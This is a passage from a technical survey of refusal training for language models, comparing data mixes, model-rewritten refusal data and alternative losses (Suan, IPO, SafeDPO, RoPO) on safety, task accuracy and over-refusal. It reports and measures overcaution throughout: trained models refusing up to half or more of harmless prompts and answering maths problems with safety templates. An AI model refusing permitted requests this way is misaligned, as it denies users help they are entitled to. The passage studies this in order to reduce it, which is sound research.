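The order of the examples could matter if a model forgets early ones or settles into refusing before it sees any harmless requests. Zbib and colleagues prepared files with harmless examples first, refusals first, the two interleaved, or everything in random order. Random order gave the widest gap between H and B in four of 15 comparisons of SFT runs, about as often as expected by chance.

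In two DPO runs on Llama with two helpful answers in each harmless pair, B was 29.5% when the data file listed the harmless pairs first and 74.8% when it listed the harmful pairs first. But the training software reshuffled the examples by default, so the training order may have differed from the file order. Neither run was repeated, and with the other kind of harmless pair, Llama's results barely differed between the two files. The gap is therefore a warning that single DPO runs can go badly wrong, but only weak evidence that order was the reason.

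The study's SFT results strongly support the idea that over-refusal comes partly from too few harmless examples. They don't show whether those examples preserve task performance, because the study has no maths or knowledge benchmark.

### Rewriting the data in the model's own words

Refusal data usually come from people or another model, so they differ from what the model being trained would write. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* tests whether this mismatch causes the loss of reasoning ability. The hypothesis is that training on unfamiliar text moves a model further from its usual way of writing, including how it reasons about maths.

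The method, DGR, first has the model that will be trained rewrite the reasoning in each safety example in its own words, and then the final response. A filter restores the original text wherever the rewrite is too long or comments on the instructions. The model then goes through ordinary SFT on the resulting data.

The researchers tested DGR on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of the reasoning model that Huang and colleagues used. They trained it on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. In the table, the reasoning average covers MATH500, GSM8K, graduate-level science questions and a harder version of MMLU. The last column gives the average percentage of safe responses to three sets of harmful prompts.

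| Training data | Reasoning average | MATH500 | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 57.8 | 81.4 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal, original | 18.5 | 10.2 | 99.5 |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7 | 65.6 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1, original | 40.7 | 54.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1 | 64.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT, original | 21.1 | 20.0 | 98.4 |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3 | 59.0 | 98.4 |

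Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 accuracy points lost with DirectRefusal but lowered safety by about 3 points. The gain with STAR-1 was much smaller. Training on the rewritten datasets still reduced average accuracy by 9 to 16 points, so either the mismatch is not the only cause or rewriting removed only part of it. The 32-billion-parameter version of the model showed the same pattern. Its average over a slightly different set of tests fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data and to 60.1% with the rewritten data.

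#### What the rewriting changed

To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained on 600 DirectRefusal examples and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Maths accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. In another experiment, accuracy after training on 600 original examples was 16.4%. This setting appears to be the same as the one with none rewritten, so results may vary by more than 10 points between runs, but the 37.4-point gain from rewriting is much larger than that.

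The rewriting made the data more varied as well as closer to the model's own style. DirectRefusal repeats one short passage of thought in every example, and rewriting it a thousand times produces many different versions. The recovery in task performance could therefore come from the added variety. Having a different model do the rewriting could separate the two explanations, because it would add variety without matching the trained model's style.

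The researchers also compared each model's answers to maths problems before and after training, and found that accuracy fell as the answers became less similar. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has stopped solving maths problems will write different answers whatever caused it to stop.

One reported reason for the low similarity is that the trained models kept repeating safety templates such as "I should not answer this question". If they answered maths problems this way, some of the apparent loss of reasoning ability was refusal. Counting these replies would show how much of DGR's gain came from fewer refusals and how much from better reasoning.

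#### How many refusals a model needs

Training on ten DirectRefusal examples raised the model's average share of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, and training on 1,000 raised it to 99.5%. This suggests that the model could already recognise harmful requests and only had to learn to refuse them.

Even a small dataset caused over-refusal, however. The original model refused none of XSTest's safe prompts, but it refused 48% of them after training on ten examples and 50% after training on 1,000. The mix of examples seems to matter more than their number. With R1-ACT, over-refusal was 56% after training on ten harmful examples but 19% after training on the full dataset, which also contains harmless requests.

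DGR used SFT on reasoning models, so its benefit for DPO is uncertain. The same rewriting could supply the chosen refusals in preference pairs, but the rejected responses would still need to differ clearly from them. A developer should check the pairs if the model writes both responses, because the collapse in refusals that Razin and colleagues reported came from pairs built that way.

### Limiting how far the model moves

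Changing the data leaves DPO's loss free to widen the gap between two responses indefinitely. Cherednichenko and Klypa designed Suan to stop earlier and to keep both responses near their original probabilities. Its loss adds two terms:

$$L_{\text{Suan}} = L_P + \beta L_R$$

$$L_P = -\ln \sigma\big(\ln \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \ln \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + \tau\big)$$

$$L_R = \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \ln \cosh\left(\frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)$$

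The preference term $L_P$ falls as the chosen response becomes more likely than the rejected one. Unlike the DPO loss, it compares the two probabilities directly, without the reference model. A pair that the model already ranks correctly therefore produces only a small gradient. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, reduces the gradient further.

The drift term $L_R$ is zero when a response has the same probability as under the reference model, and it grows as that probability moves in either direction. The cosh function makes the penalty rise gently at first and then almost linearly, so the pull back toward the reference probability never exceeds β/2.

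Training stops roughly where these forces balance. With β at 0.1, the drift term pulls on each response with a weight of at most 0.05. The preference term's push falls to 0.05 once the chosen response is about seven times as likely as the rejected one. Beyond that point, the drift term can outweigh it and pull both responses back.

Suan's loss can also differ between outcomes that have the same DPO loss. In an earlier example, training raised the chosen response's log-probability from −40 to −38 and lowered the rejected one's from −35 to −45. In another, from the same starting values, the chosen response's log-probability fell to −45 and the rejected one's to −52. DPO's loss is 0.26 in both cases, but Suan's is 0.47 in the first and 0.96 in the second, where the chosen response became less likely.

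One weakness is that the preference term uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is lower for longer texts. Suppose a short refusal has a log-probability of −20 and a long harmful answer has one of −200. The refusal already scores much higher, so this pair has little effect on training, even if the model nearly always starts its reply by complying.

#### IPO and SafeDPO

IPO and SafeDPO change the size of the gap in different ways. IPO penalises the squared distance between the gap and a fixed target, 1/(2κ), where the developer chooses κ. With κ at 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises if training widens the gap beyond 5.

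SafeDPO uses labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe. It swaps the two responses in a pair if the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, and it discards pairs in which both are unsafe. It also adds an offset to the DPO loss when only one response is safe. If a label of 1 means unsafe, as the method's purpose suggests, the offset pushes training toward a wider gap between the safe and unsafe responses.

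Cherednichenko and Klypa compared these losses on eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. After a supervised warm-up on Alpaca's general instructions, they trained each model with every method on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety pairs. The table averages their published scores over the eight models. HarmBench measures the attack success rate, ARC contains school science questions, and a judge model scored the MT-Bench answers from 1 to 5.

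| Method | HarmBench attacks (%) | Over-refusal on XSTest (%) | MT-Bench (1–5) | MMLU (%) | ARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.6 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 59.0 | 72.7 |
| DPO | 4.8 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 54.6 | 71.7 |
| IPO | 26.3 | 7.1 | 4.1 | 58.3 | 72.8 |
| SafeDPO | 5.1 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 49.9 | 61.3 |
| Suan | 11.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 57.7 | 71.5 |

DPO reduced successful attacks the most, but it made the models refuse about a quarter of XSTest's safe prompts and lowered MMLU accuracy by 4.4 points. IPO preserved nearly all of the models' original behaviour, including much of their compliance with harmful requests. Suan achieved intermediate safety with little over-refusal and a small drop in MMLU accuracy.

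MMLU scores fell more under methods that aim for a wider gap between preferred and rejected responses. The drop was 0.7 points for IPO, which caps the gap, 4.4 for DPO, which has no cap, and 9.0 for SafeDPO, which probably aims for an even wider gap than DPO. This pattern supports the view that moving too far from the reference model harms general knowledge. Despite its larger drop on MMLU, SafeDPO was no safer than DPO on HarmBench.

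It is harder to tell whether displacement of the chosen response causes the loss of task performance. On Gemma-2, the chosen responses lost probability under DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan prevented this. But Suan also changed how strongly each pair affects the model and how far the rejected response's probability can fall. Any of these changes could have preserved the MMLU scores.

#### How far to trust the comparison

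Suan's results do not fully support the claim that it preserves answer quality. Its average ARC score was slightly below DPO's. Mistral's ARC score fell 11.9 points after Suan, from 78.7% to 66.8%, about twice as much as after DPO. OLMo's MMLU score fell by between 4.7 and 6.8 points with every preference method, and only slightly less with Suan than with IPO.

Some of the drop in performance after DPO may also be due to unusable answers. After DPO, the DeepSeek model scored 19.7% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it refused some questions or answered them in the wrong format. The average drop for the other models is 3.4 points.

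The comparison also favours Suan because the researchers tuned its settings on Llama, using three of the benchmarks they later reported results on, and left the other methods at their defaults. All the preference training apparently used a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ with adapters, nearly seven times the rate that Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. A lower rate might have reduced DPO's over-refusal. The MT-Bench scores depend on a single judge model.

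The choice of data mattered about as much as the choice of loss. On AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, DPO averaged 3.9 out of 5 with PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.5 with hh-rlhf. The hh-rlhf set was nearly twice as large, so the amount of training may explain part of that difference. Switching from DPO to Suan on PKU-SafeRLHF raised the average from 3.9 to 4.4.

#### Changing β instead of the loss

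Raising β in DPO would be a simpler way to limit movement, but as described earlier, β controlled Llama-3.1's drift only loosely. Cherednichenko and Klypa cite earlier work that found DPO performs best with β near 0.1 and worst at 1 or above or at about 0.01, the value at which Llama's answers collapsed. With Suan, a larger β consistently kept the model closer to the reference. At every β they tried, Suan also led to less over-refusal and better answers than DPO, but they report this only for Llama-3.1.

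### Restricting how the weights can change

A developer can restrict how training can change the weights instead of changing the loss. Yang and colleagues designed RoPO to preserve the angles between a model's weight vectors. They believe these angles store some of the model's knowledge.

RoPO freezes the original weights and learns a rotation that applies to all the vectors in a weight matrix together. A normal training step can change the angles between these vectors, but a shared rotation preserves them. RoPO also learns to stretch or shrink the vectors, which does not affect the angles either. It trains 0.0086% as many parameters as full training does.

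RoPO removed much of the extra length that DPO added to the Mistral model's answers on AlpacaEval 2. The average length was 1,038 with RoPO and 1,347 with DPO, and RoPO also had a higher length-adjusted win rate. But LoPO, which appears to be DPO with a small LoRA adapter, gave even shorter answers, averaging 962. Restricting the updates may therefore explain most of the effect on length, whether or not the restriction preserves angles.

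Yang and colleagues report no obvious loss of knowledge with RoPO, but they did not use refusal data in this test. There was also little loss to prevent, since ordinary DPO lowered average accuracy on common-sense questions by only 1.2 points. RoPO preserves the angles between a layer's weight vectors, which does not guarantee that the model keeps its skills. For example, rotating every vector by 180 degrees keeps all the angles but reverses the sign of the layer's output.

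Training small adapters does not always prevent losses in task performance. In the repair experiments, DPO with LoRA adapters lowered Llama's general ability by about 8 points. In the DGR study, however, s1.1-7B with an adapter trained on the rewritten DirectRefusal data had a reasoning average of 59.2%, slightly above the original 57.8%, and 98.7% of its responses to harmful prompts were safe.

This is the only result here in which a model became much safer without any drop in average reasoning accuracy. But the comparison run looks odd, because an adapter trained on the original data left five of the eight published scores, including all three main safety scores, exactly as they were before training. Either that adapter had almost no effect or the table contains an error. The result needs to be replicated before a developer relies on it.

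### A procedure for developers

A developer who has tuned a model for a task and now wants it to refuse harmful requests could work in this order.

1. Measure task accuracy, over-refusal and the harmful-response rate before refusal training, and choose an acceptable level for each. Zbib and colleagues required an H of at least 90% and then picked the version with the lowest B. Raising that requirement to 95% increased B by between 8 and 23 points in the four models that could meet it.
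2. Try SFT on a small number of refusals mixed with many harmless requests and examples of the tuned task. Ten refusals made a reasoning model much safer, and a 5% share was enough for four of the five Arabic-capable models. The task examples are a precaution, because models in the multilingual study lost translation ability when their data contained no translations.
3. Have the tuned model rewrite the refusals in its own words, and check that they do not all repeat one template. This preserved the most accuracy in the DGR experiments.
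4. Use DPO only if the model still complies too often. Remove pairs in which both responses refuse or both comply, since such pairs caused refusals to collapse.
5. Start with a β near 0.1 and a low learning rate. If task accuracy falls, compare the result with IPO or Suan, which lost less on MMLU than DPO did. Check the harmful-response rate as well, because both left the models less safe.
6. Repeat the chosen run with different random seeds and sort the wrong answers into refusals, format errors and real mistakes. One of Llama's DPO runs refused 75% of harmless prompts, while a nearly identical run refused 30%.
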